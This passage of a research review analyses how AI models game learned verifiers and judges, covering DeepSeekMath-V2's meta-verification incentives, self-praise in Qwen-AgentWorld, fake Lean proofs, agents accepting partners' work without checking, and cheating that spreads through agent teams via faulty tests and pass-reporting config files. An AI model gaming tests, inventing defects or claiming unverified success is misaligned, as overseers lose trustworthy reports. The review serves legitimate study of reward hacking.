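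The results so far give this argument some support, since the generator's accuracy held steady or improved in several runs where the critic bluffed. But accuracy collapsed when there was no limit on how much the critic could write. Brown-Cohen and Kenton find the critic's behaviour worrying, partly because the restrictions that control it may also suppress useful criticism.

Discarding the critic is also harder when both roles share weights, because the model that developers keep is the one that learned to invent quotations when given the critic's instructions. Its first answers to maths problems may be unaffected, but Kenton and colleagues did not test whether it misleads people more in other tasks. This is worth testing because Beigi and colleagues found that gaming learned in one task can appear in another. Separate weights would avoid the problem but would need twice the memory.

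For a team that uses its critic after training, the same behaviour is a serious fault. A refiner given the correct answer, 47, and a forceful claim that it contains a fatal error may well change it to 53. A programmer who relies on such a critic to review code would waste time on false alarms and eventually ignore real ones. The reward 1 − r never encourages the critic to approve good work, so a critic trained this way is a poor choice for either job. Where correctness labels exist, developers could instead reward the critic for accurate verdicts, as Kenton and colleagues did in their classification experiment. Without labels, they can at least limit it to objections that someone can check.

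## Reports from large training runs that use learned verifiers

Most of the experiments so far trained fairly small models on problems with known answers. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a very large model to write mathematical proofs, which a program can't check against an answer key. The reward was a learned verifier's score, and a meta-verifier checked the verifier's reasons.

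### How DeepSeek trained the three roles

DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems from a mathematics forum and had an earlier model write proofs. Experts graded a sample of these proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any defects and gives its own score. If the verifier's score is s′ and the experts' score is s, its reward is

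- 1 − |s′ − s|

provided that it follows the required format.

The reward here depends only on the score, so a verifier could give a bad proof the right score and invent the defects. Suppose a proof for the counting problem fails to subtract the overlap and ends in 53. A verifier that scores it 0 by falsely claiming there are only 32 multiples of 3 gets the same reward as one that points out the double counting. *R-Align* (2026), a paper on training judges, calls this "spurious correctness".

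The reward can even encourage the verifier to invent defects. If the verifier estimates that a proof has a 40% chance of being flawless, a 20% chance of having a minor error and a 40% chance of having a fatal one, a score of 0.5 earns an average reward of 0.6, while scores of 0 and 1 each earn 0.5. A score of 0.5 implies some defect, so a verifier that hedges has to name one even if it has found none.

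To prevent this, experts also graded the verifier's analyses, and DeepSeek trained the meta-verifier to reproduce those grades. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, which is 0 if every reported defect is imaginary. On held-out proofs, the average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier predicted the experts' scores as accurately as before. But the meta-verifier gave these grades, and DeepSeek had trained the verifier to raise them, so new grades from experts would have been stronger evidence.

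The meta-verifier checks for false alarms but not missed errors. Its instructions are to accept any analysis that reports no defects, even if the proof contains obvious ones. Suppose the experts scored a proof 0.5 and the verifier can't find the flaw. Inventing a defect and scoring the proof 0.5 used to earn the full reward and now earns nothing, while calling the proof flawless earns a reward of 0.5 under both rules. The new rule discourages invented defects, but it also pushes the verifier toward accepting proofs with subtle flaws, which is the error a generator can exploit. The unchanged accuracy doesn't rule out such a shift, because false acceptances could have replaced false rejections.

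### Where the expert labels drop out

In each round of training, DeepSeek trains the verifier, then starts the generator from the verifier's weights and trains it on the verifier's scores. The next round's verifier starts from a model that combines the skills of both. All three roles therefore descend from the same models and probably share many blind spots.

As the generator improves, its errors become harder to spot, and the verifier needs labels for the new proofs. Experts supplied these at first, with the verifier's analyses to help them. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced them:

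- The verifier analyses each proof many times.
- For every analysis that reports defects, the meta-verifier votes several times on whether they are real.
- If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive the vote, the proof gets that score.
- If no reported defect survives in any analysis, the proof gets 1.
- DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

Repeating the analysis helps catch errors that the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis has a 20% chance of finding a flaw, eight independent analyses all miss it 17% of the time, and 64 all miss it less than once in a million. But if the verifier never checks for double counting, more analyses won't help, and the proof that ends in 53 enters the training data as flawless.

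The project therefore began as arrangement (b) and moved toward (c), since the trained models produced the labels in the last two rounds. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks, but they give no figure.

### What the generator's reward encourages

When DeepSeek asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. DeepSeek therefore made part of its reward depend on the self-assessment. With s now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the generator's own grade and m the meta-verifier's grade for the self-assessment, the reward is

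- R = 0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·m

The table shows the reward in five cases, with m = 1.

| Proof | Verifier's score | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, but the verifier accepts it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, but the verifier accepts it | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

If the verifier detects the flaw, the generator receives a reward of 0.24 for admitting it and nothing for hiding it. If the verifier misses the flaw, admitting it lowers the generator's reward by 0.24. The generator's instructions state that cheating will be noticed and penalised, but this is true only for flaws the verifier detects.

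If the generator has found a fatal flaw that it can't repair, and the verifier catches such flaws with probability c, the average reward is 0.24c + 0.76(1 − c) for admitting the flaw and 1 − c for hiding it. The difference is 0.24(2c − 1), so admitting the flaw has the higher average reward only if the verifier catches such flaws more than half the time. Giving the self-assessment a larger weight would strengthen the incentive without changing that threshold. The threshold rises to two-thirds if the meta-verifier gives honest admissions only half marks.

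The reward therefore trains the generator to predict the verifier's score. If the verifier is good, this is nearly the same as training the generator to be honest. But when the generator makes an error that the verifier usually misses, it earns more reward by claiming success than by admitting the error.

### What the expert grades show

The best evidence that the generator learned mathematics comes from contest problems, where experts graded the final proofs. DeepSeek's system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the top human score was 90. A generator that had mainly learned to fool its verifier wouldn't achieve these results.

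These results depended on an extensive search. For each problem, the system wrote 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times, and revised the best of them until one passed all 64 checks or 16 rounds had passed. The grades therefore apply to heavily filtered proofs and don't show how often an unfiltered proof is wrong but passes a single check.

Shao and colleagues add that the fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, and that on the others the generator typically identified the real faults in its proofs. This is encouraging, because a generator that had learned to deceive would have declared success on those too. But the three contests contain only 24 problems, and the system failed to fully solve just four of them, so there were few chances to observe deception.

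Other results rely on DeepSeek's own verifier. On 91 in-house problems, it rated the generator's proofs above those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike its competitors, the generator had been trained to satisfy this line of verifiers, which gives it an advantage even if its proofs are no better. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 IMO, the verifier also gave high scores to the proofs that the generator graded highest. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator can assess its own proofs accurately, but it may show only that the generator had learned to predict the verifier's scores, which it was rewarded for doing.

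For these results, DeepSeek took a majority vote over 8 or 32 analyses. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that voting hardly improves a verifier, because the vote misses any error that most analyses miss. They instead rejected a proof as soon as any check found an error, and examined smaller and smaller pieces of the proofs that survived. On 1,000 olympiad solutions, GPT-5-mini accepted about a third of the faulty proofs with a single check and 18% with this method. The method also raised the share of correct proofs it rejected from 8% to 15%. DeepSeek's contest search was similarly strict in looking for a proof that passed all 64 checks.

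Expert labels also contain errors. Huang, Tang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that human graders had marked correct but GPT-5 had rejected. In nine of them, GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders had missed. If DeepSeek's experts made similar mistakes, the verifier learned from some incorrect labels.

### How often verifiers accept wrong proofs

Shao and colleagues report neither the share of wrong proofs that the verifier accepts nor the share of accepted proofs that are wrong. The closest available figures come from *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which tested how well general-purpose models verify model-written proofs. The last column counts a rejection only if the model's reasons and the location of the error also match expert annotations.

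| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a later DeepSeek model, accepted 29% of the invalid proofs. About a fifth of its correct rejections gave reasons that didn't match the experts' findings, which is the fault meta-verification was meant to reduce. Skill at writing proofs didn't guarantee skill at checking them. Claude Opus 4.8 was among the better provers in the same benchmark but rejected the fewest invalid proofs.

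A catch rate of 71% is above the threshold at which the generator's reward favours honesty, but it is an average. The verifier presumably catches some kinds of error nearly always and others less than half the time. These proofs also came from models that had not trained against the verifier being tested, so its catch rate during training could be lower. However, DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier was trained specifically for this task and may be more accurate than a general-purpose model.

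### Self-praise in Qwen-AgentWorld

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes clear gaming in a large training run. The model simulates the environments in which software agents work by predicting what a terminal, website or phone would show after an agent's command. The team trains agents inside these simulations.

A language model scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including factual accuracy and consistency. The team multiplies the average by 5, for a score between 5 and 25. Some training examples also come with a program that checks the prediction and awards 0 or 25. The team weights the judge's score and the program's result 9 to 1.

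The model learned to write praise into its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised the score without making the simulation more faithful. Liu and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues, saw the same behavior in smaller experiments, so it doesn't seem specific to one judge or task. It could also harm agents trained in the simulation, which might learn to expect confirmation that their commands worked when a real terminal would print nothing.

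The Qwen team describes the program's checks as an objective anchor, since praise can't change their result. But the checks count for fairly little in the reward. If the 9-to-1 ratio gives the weights on a single example, passing the check adds 2.5 points, while praise that raises all five of the judge's ratings by one point adds 4.5. A model could then earn more reward by inserting praise, even if the praise made its prediction fail the check. Many examples also have no check. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, a small share of known answers was enough, but their logarithmic reward penalised a detected error much more heavily.

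The other two remedies probably matter at least as much. The judge first identifies which parts of the output are predictable, and those must match exactly, so praise in them earns nothing. The team also extracts the prediction and shows the judge only that, so the judge doesn't see any self-praise in the model's reasoning. The account includes examples of the behaviour but no figures for how common it was before or after these changes, and it doesn't separate the effects of the three remedies.

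The team tried two simpler rewards. In one, the judge chose which of two predictions was closer to the real output, and the model learned slowly. In the other, the judge decided whether a prediction could have come from a real environment, and the model hardly learned at all. The judge often rejected good predictions, even some nearly identical to the real output. A reward can therefore fail because it is too noisy to learn from, before the model finds a way to game it.

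### Learned judges at other laboratories

DeepSeek has become more willing to rely on learned judges since it trained *DeepSeek-R1*, when it used them only briefly because it feared the model would game them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that judges its own work on tasks that are hard to check by rule. The model grades answers against rubrics, and DeepSeek trains its judging and answering together, using a small set of human annotations.

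*DeepSeek-V4* describes the resulting scores as highly robust but offers no comparison to support this. The arrangement resembles the one in which Dash and colleagues saw a model learn to approve everything it wrote. DeepSeek trains the judge directly, which may prevent that collapse, as labelled examples did in Dash and colleagues' experiment, but that would depend on how many annotations DeepSeek used and whether it kept adding new ones. DeepSeek also trains more than ten specialist models and has the final model imitate them, so a habit that one specialist's judge rewarded could carry over to the final model.

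Like DeepSeek, the Chinese company StepFun checks its judge's reasons. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a judge that compares pairs of answers. A second model, MetaRM, lowers the judge's training reward when the judge reaches the right preference through faulty logic. The report compares results with and without MetaRM, which few such reports do. Over 200 steps of reinforcement learning, the version with MetaRM scored 0.5% to 3% higher on every benchmark. This suggests that training a judge to reason better slightly improves the reward it gives. It is weak evidence about gaming, which took more than 200 steps to appear in some of the small experiments.

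MetaRM in *R-Align* has more information than DeepSeek's meta-verifier because it compares the judge's reasoning with a reference explanation. It can therefore penalise a judge for overlooking the main error. For example, a judge gets no credit for criticising style when the reference identifies a calculation error. But this method requires a reference for each case, and for some datasets a model writes it after seeing the correct verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trains its second model on human critiques, then uses it to grade critiques of answers that no person has reviewed. As in DeepSeek's last two rounds, human judgment influences those grades only through a model.

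*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu, reports training with fixed rules and two kinds of learned judge. It describes judges that output only a score as efficient but easier to game, and judges that write out an evaluation as more robust but noisier. This agrees with some of the small experiments, although generators in those experiments eventually fooled the judges that wrote evaluations too.

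### A proof checker that was not learned

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, shows that a model can game a verifier even when the verifier isn't learned. The model writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. Around step 80, the share of training proofs that passed rose sharply because the model had found loopholes in the checking procedure and was writing fake proofs.

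The team wrote a program to analyse the structure of each proof and detect the cheats, then resumed training from step 80 with the corrected reward. It also had the models from the gamed and corrected runs write proofs for 1,024 training problems. The corrected model cheated less and produced more valid proofs.

The team could do this because valid Lean proofs have an exact standard, which a stricter program can enforce. For a written proof or an essay, the researchers would need another judge to decide which successes were fake. The sudden jump was also an obvious warning. If a generator slowly learned what its verifier misses, the curve would rise smoothly and look like progress.

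### What the reports leave out

None of these reports includes the comparisons that would best show whether large models learn to please their verifiers. DeepSeek could have trained one generator against a verifier that kept learning and another against a frozen copy, then had experts grade the proofs from both. It could also have removed the meta-verifier and checked whether the generator's proofs got worse. Such runs are expensive at this scale, and a company that already has a working model has little commercial reason to pay for them.

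Outsiders can't easily run them either. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) call DeepSeekMath-V2's training hard to reproduce because DeepSeek didn't release the training data or reward functions and the method needs human judgments at several stages. They trained a much smaller prover, with 4 billion parameters, and published the whole procedure. In the first stage, the prover learned to imitate 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2. They deliberately kept incorrect proofs because these might still teach the model how to write proofs. If DeepSeekMath-V2 had learned to make flawed arguments look complete, the small model could have learned to do the same.

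Companies also choose which problems to disclose. The Qwen and LongCat teams both described gaming and a remedy for it, but other teams may have left out problems they couldn't solve. Teams may also have missed some gaming, since a subtle gap in a long proof is harder to recognise than praise in a terminal's output. A report that mentions no gaming is therefore weak evidence that none occurred.

DeepSeek could fill part of this gap with fairly little extra work. Its experts already graded proofs in the early rounds and checked the automatic labels later. If they graded a random sample of the proofs that the verifier accepted in each round, the share they rejected would show whether the generator was improving at mathematics faster than at passing the verifier.

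## Agent teams that learn from feedback without retraining

A model's weights stay fixed after training, but its behaviour can still change with its context, which may include teammates' messages, notes from earlier tasks and feedback on past work. An agent could therefore learn what its evaluator accepts within one long job, much as generators in the earlier experiments did through weight updates.

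When agents learn without retraining, three kinds of behaviour are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent that would normally answer 47 in the counting problem submits 53. It may be imitating a teammate whose work it used as a model. It may be yielding, or giving up its own answer because its teammates gave another. Or it may be exploiting the evaluator, having learned from feedback that 53 passes. Only the last is gaming, and it doesn't require a teammate. Researchers can separate the three by removing the teammate or the evaluator and checking whether the behaviour continues.

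### Two agents that stop checking each other's work

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang designed earlier that year. Two copies of a model play ten episodes. In each episode, each agent uses software tools to solve its own task, such as analysing code or extracting records, and the tools produce a log. The agents then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work, so each is both a generator and a verifier.

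The instructions allow an agent to accept only if it has received its partner's complete log. This is impossible in the main version of the game, because logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long and an agent can send only five messages of 200 characters each. The rule therefore permits only a "reject" verdict. After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the work's actual correctness. Each then writes a private note, which stays in its memory.

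With Qwen3.6-27B, no agent broke the rule in the first episode, but more than half had broken it by the third and all had by the sixth. Luo and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents accept without the log. The collusion rate was 65% over all ten episodes and 97.5% over the last four.

The private notes suggest how this happens. In 78% of cases where feedback contradicted a rejection, the agent wrote a note that loosened the rule. It accepted in the next episode after 72% of those notes, but only 9% of the time without such a note. The notes could be rationalisations rather than causes. But Shi and colleagues found less collusion when they restricted the agents' memory of earlier episodes, so accumulated history seems to matter.

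### Why blind acceptance earns more

An agent's verdict earns 10 points if it matches the truth and nothing otherwise. Let p be the probability that the partner's work is correct. Without the log, the expected rewards are

- 10p for accepting
- 10(1 − p) for rejecting

The model solves about 86% of its tasks, so accepting blindly earns 8.6 points on average, while following the rule earns 1.4. Accepting is better whenever the success rate p is above ½, and its advantage grows as the partner improves. In the solver–auditor game, checking also becomes less worthwhile as the work improves.

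Neither formula includes the partner's verdict, so the agents don't need to exchange favours. Luo and colleagues tested this by pairing an ordinary agent with one they had trained to keep rejecting. The ordinary agent still accepted without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when its partner was also untrained. Tirole's lenient supervisor gets something in return from the worker, but this agent was lenient toward a partner that gave it almost nothing. So "collusion" is a slightly misleading name. The game mainly isolates how an agent exploits an evaluator, which here is feedback that rewards a correct verdict whether or not the agent checked anything.

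The payoffs don't fully explain the behaviour. The ten models in the original study solved between 82% and 91.5% of their tasks, so all had a strong incentive to accept. Yet their collusion rates ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

Verification is meant to catch the 14% of the work that was wrong, and blind acceptance misses it. In the main version, 10.5% of the untrained agents' verdicts accepted wrong work. One could partly defend the agents, since the rule was impossible to satisfy and blind acceptance was usually right.

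### Why a penalty is hard to set

An obvious remedy is to penalise agents for accepting bad work. Suppose a correct verdict earns +1 and a wrong one −1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting work that is wrong. The expected rewards without the log are then

- p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) for accepting
- (1 − p) − p for rejecting

Accepting is still better if the penalty λ is below (4p − 2)/(1 − p). That threshold is 1 when p is 60%, about 10 when p is 86%, 36 when p is 95% and 196 when p is 99%. Developers would have to know how accurate the partner is and raise the penalty as the partner improves. Luo and colleagues add that with a large penalty, a few rare events would dominate the training signal.

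A large penalty would also discourage legitimate acceptances. A verifier that has read the log and is 95% sure the work is correct has the same expected reward for accepting as one that has read nothing but knows its partner is right 95% of the time. Any penalty that stops the verifier that read nothing from accepting therefore also stops the one that read the log.

### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

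Luo and colleagues instead made the reward depend on whether the log had arrived. A program checked this by searching the partner's messages for the log's text.

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log received, work wrong | −1 | +1 |
| No log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is now better by one point for any value of p. When the log is available, rejecting everything is not the best strategy, because a correct verdict based on the log earns more than a rejection without it.

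This remedy does change the weights. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 games of six episodes, some of which allowed messages long enough to carry the log. A separate reward for solving its own task kept the model from getting worse at it. During the games, the agents still saw the old feedback, which marked their rejections as wrong.

On ten held-out task sequences, collusion fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%, while task success barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. The trained agents still wrote notes that loosened the rule after 32% of contradicted rejections, but they acted on only 9% of those notes. When Luo and colleagues reworded the rule, the collusion rate was zero for the trained agents and 51.7% for the untrained model.

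In the version where the log can't arrive, success means rejecting nearly everything, including a great deal of correct work, so the version with longer messages is a better test of whether verification became useful. There, the share of verdicts that accepted correct work based on the complete log rose from 40.5% to 50.5%, and the share that accepted any work, correct or not, without the complete log fell from 47.5% to 33.0%. Some of the remaining unsupported acceptances followed a log that arrived nearly complete or in a slightly different format. The method needs a rule whose evidence a program can recognise, such as "approve the code only after the tests pass". A rule that requires a sound argument would be much harder to enforce this way.

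### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents may also learn from feedback on a teammate's work. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* with 17 experiments on 20,111 agents, fixing each experiment's design and main analysis in advance. Most of the agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and none received any training.

The agents wrote programs for problems in which one visible test has the wrong expected value, so every correct program fails it. For the counting problem, the expected value in such a test would be 53. The instructions forbade writing code for specific test inputs and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

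In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheating submission labelled "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

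However, a third of the team members had already cheated in the first round, when the record was empty and so they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The table compares results for gpt-5.6-luna from several of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, without the sentence about acceptance | 6% |
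| Only the sentence about acceptance | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, without a label or the sentence | 64% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat, with the sentence | 96% |

The second row isolates exploiting the evaluator, because agents had no teammate's work to imitate. The third row comes close to isolating imitation, because the record did not show that the cheat had succeeded. But agents could run the visible tests themselves, so the teammate's code also gave them a working method. Social pressure seems to have had little effect. When the cheating teammate also recommended the cheat in a chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 without the message.

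Rejecting cheats gave limited protection against later cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. That experiment had no comparison group with an empty record. gpt-5.6-luna cheated in 6% to 44% of cases when it could see no earlier cheat, so exposure may explain only part of the 34%. Agents could also see that the rejected code passed the visible tests, which may have influenced them more than the rejection label.

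A warning from an honest teammate worked better if it came early. It reduced cheating from 64% to 21% when the cheat had no label. In another experiment, when the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and no submission had a label. One planted agent in each network always cheated. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds. Cheating spread on only one of the two problems, and on the other all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the risk of contagion depends heavily on the task.

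The habit carried over to new problems within the same conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat on the first problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. Most of the effect therefore disappeared when the conversation ended, as expected if the weights had not changed.

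### Copying without a score

Imitation is easier to isolate if the copying agent has no feedback to exploit. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to produce agents that cheat on programming tests. One cheat was a configuration file that makes the testing software report failures as passes. The researchers then showed three to ten of those agents' programs to models without this training and asked the models to solve a different task.

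With ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 used a known cheat, a configuration file, in 84.9% of its programs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, but GPT-5.5 in only 0.4%. The models copied a cruder trick, ending the program before any test could fail, much less often. Hu and colleagues point out that the configuration file looks like an ordinary part of a test setup, so a model might copy it without recognising it as a cheat. Copying alone is therefore poor evidence that an agent wants approval.

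Vaid found almost the reverse ranking of companies. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, while every OpenAI model cheated more after seeing one. The studies used different models and different cheats, so neither ranking is strong evidence of how a developer's models behave in general.

### Models that revise their work for a judge

Before these experiments, *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) examined whether gaming could occur within a conversation, using GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 as both author and judge. The judge commented on a college application essay and scored it from 1 to 10, the author rewrote it, and the two repeated this five times. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above those of human graders, whose scores fell in the last round. The gap was smaller with GPT-4.

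The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones seems to reflect a problem with the judge more than a strategy the author learned for pleasing it. Pan and colleagues also had a fresh copy of the judge score each essay without seeing the earlier exchange, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the essays had contained tricks that fooled GPT-3.5, the fresh copy should have scored them too high as well. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different amounts of the history. The shared conversation therefore seems to have raised the judge's scores, perhaps because the judge could see the author following its advice.

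Newer results on revision are more favourable. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, tested seven recent models in all 49 pairings of writer and grader. Over two revisions, the average grade rose from 59% to 76%. Graders other than the writer's own model gave the final projects an average of 73%, compared with 65% for projects revised without feedback. Without the weakest writer, Claude Haiku 4.5, these averages were 78% and 74%. The feedback thus led to improvements that also showed in other models' grades. Unlike Pan and colleagues' judge, these graders received a report of whether the code ran, and the writers started each revision in a new session.

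Models graded their own final projects about 9 points higher than other models did, but they did not consistently favor their own work. Haiku graded its own work 37 points higher, while Claude Opus 5.5 graded its own 7 points lower, and lenient graders tended to be lenient with everyone. About half of the grade changes between rounds were no larger than the differences when a grader marked the same project again.

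Agreement between these graders still doesn't show that a project is good. Alexander planted seven faults, one at a time, in a project with a high grade. Only one of them, replacing the real data with simulated data, lowered the grade substantially.

*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) tests a related worry, that a model will reject good corrections to its own draft. A program first confirmed that each correction was an improvement. Across four model families, the model that had written the draft was no less likely to accept the correction than a fresh model.

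Gaming is clearer when developers search for instructions that raise a judge's score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for a second model, which reviewed legal documents. The rewritten instructions made the reviewer open every explanation with a stock passage full of the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations the judge approved rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the reviewer was no more precise at finding defects. The reviewer had no teammate to imitate or yield to, so this is exploitation of an evaluator, stored in a prompt instead of in weights. It is one incident from a production system with small test sets, and it doesn't show how often this happens.

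The evaluator does not have to be a language model. In an earlier study included in *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues had agents repeatedly revise code to raise a score. The score improved without a gain on the real task in 73.8% of runs on one benchmark and 46.8% on another.

### Agents that give way in discussion

Agents in a discussion may abandon a correct answer even when nobody rewards them for agreeing. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured this in 23 open models. Each model answered a question alone, then again after reading that several peers all favoured another answer. When the peers were all wrong, the models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The rate was 54.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 71.0% on SimpleQA,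 which asks for isolated facts. Most of the new answers matched the peers' answer.

Some of this apparent yielding may be a reaction to repeated text. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) inserted a wrong answer six times without attributing it to anyone. Six small models then abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when asked to check again. Attributing the same statements to numbered people lowered the rate to 57.4%, while attributing them to a panel of experts raised it to 79.4%. Only the difference between the attributed and unattributed rates measures deference to a speaker, and in these models it was fairly small.

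Some agents would also have changed their answers without peer influence. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer multiple-choice questions and then reconsider those on which they disagreed. The agents changed 37% of these answers without seeing what the others had said. Of the answers they kept, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer when the agents could see their peers' choices. This separates the influence of peers from the effect of reconsidering, but it doesn't distinguish deference from the effect of repeated text.

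Such changes are not always harmful. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, 349 of them corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) found a more favourable balance in 6,925 debates between copies of the same model. The debates turned 253 correct majorities into wrong ones, but keeping the initial majority in every case would have prevented 804 corrections as well as 251 of these losses. Hao and colleagues found that a full exchange of reasoning produced no better majority vote than private reconsideration, but debate did better in a follow-up by Li and colleagues. The value of discussion evidently varies with the models and the questions.

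*Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) reports that excessive agreement can make a debating team less accurate than a single agent. But making agents more stubborn can also make them reject correct answers. Hussain and Nielbo tested the strongest existing remedy, telling a model to reflect before answering. They found that the model kept 7.9 percentage points more of its correct MMLU answers but was 15.3 points less likely to adopt a correct answer from its peers. Working through the problem first improved both rates, by 7.2 and 9.6 points respectively, but only on subjects where the models could reliably derive the answer.

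The same weakness could make a verifier easy to exploit, as it did with Zhou's anchored judge. A generator can benefit from this weakness without having learned anything about the verifier, since stating a wrong answer confidently may be enough.
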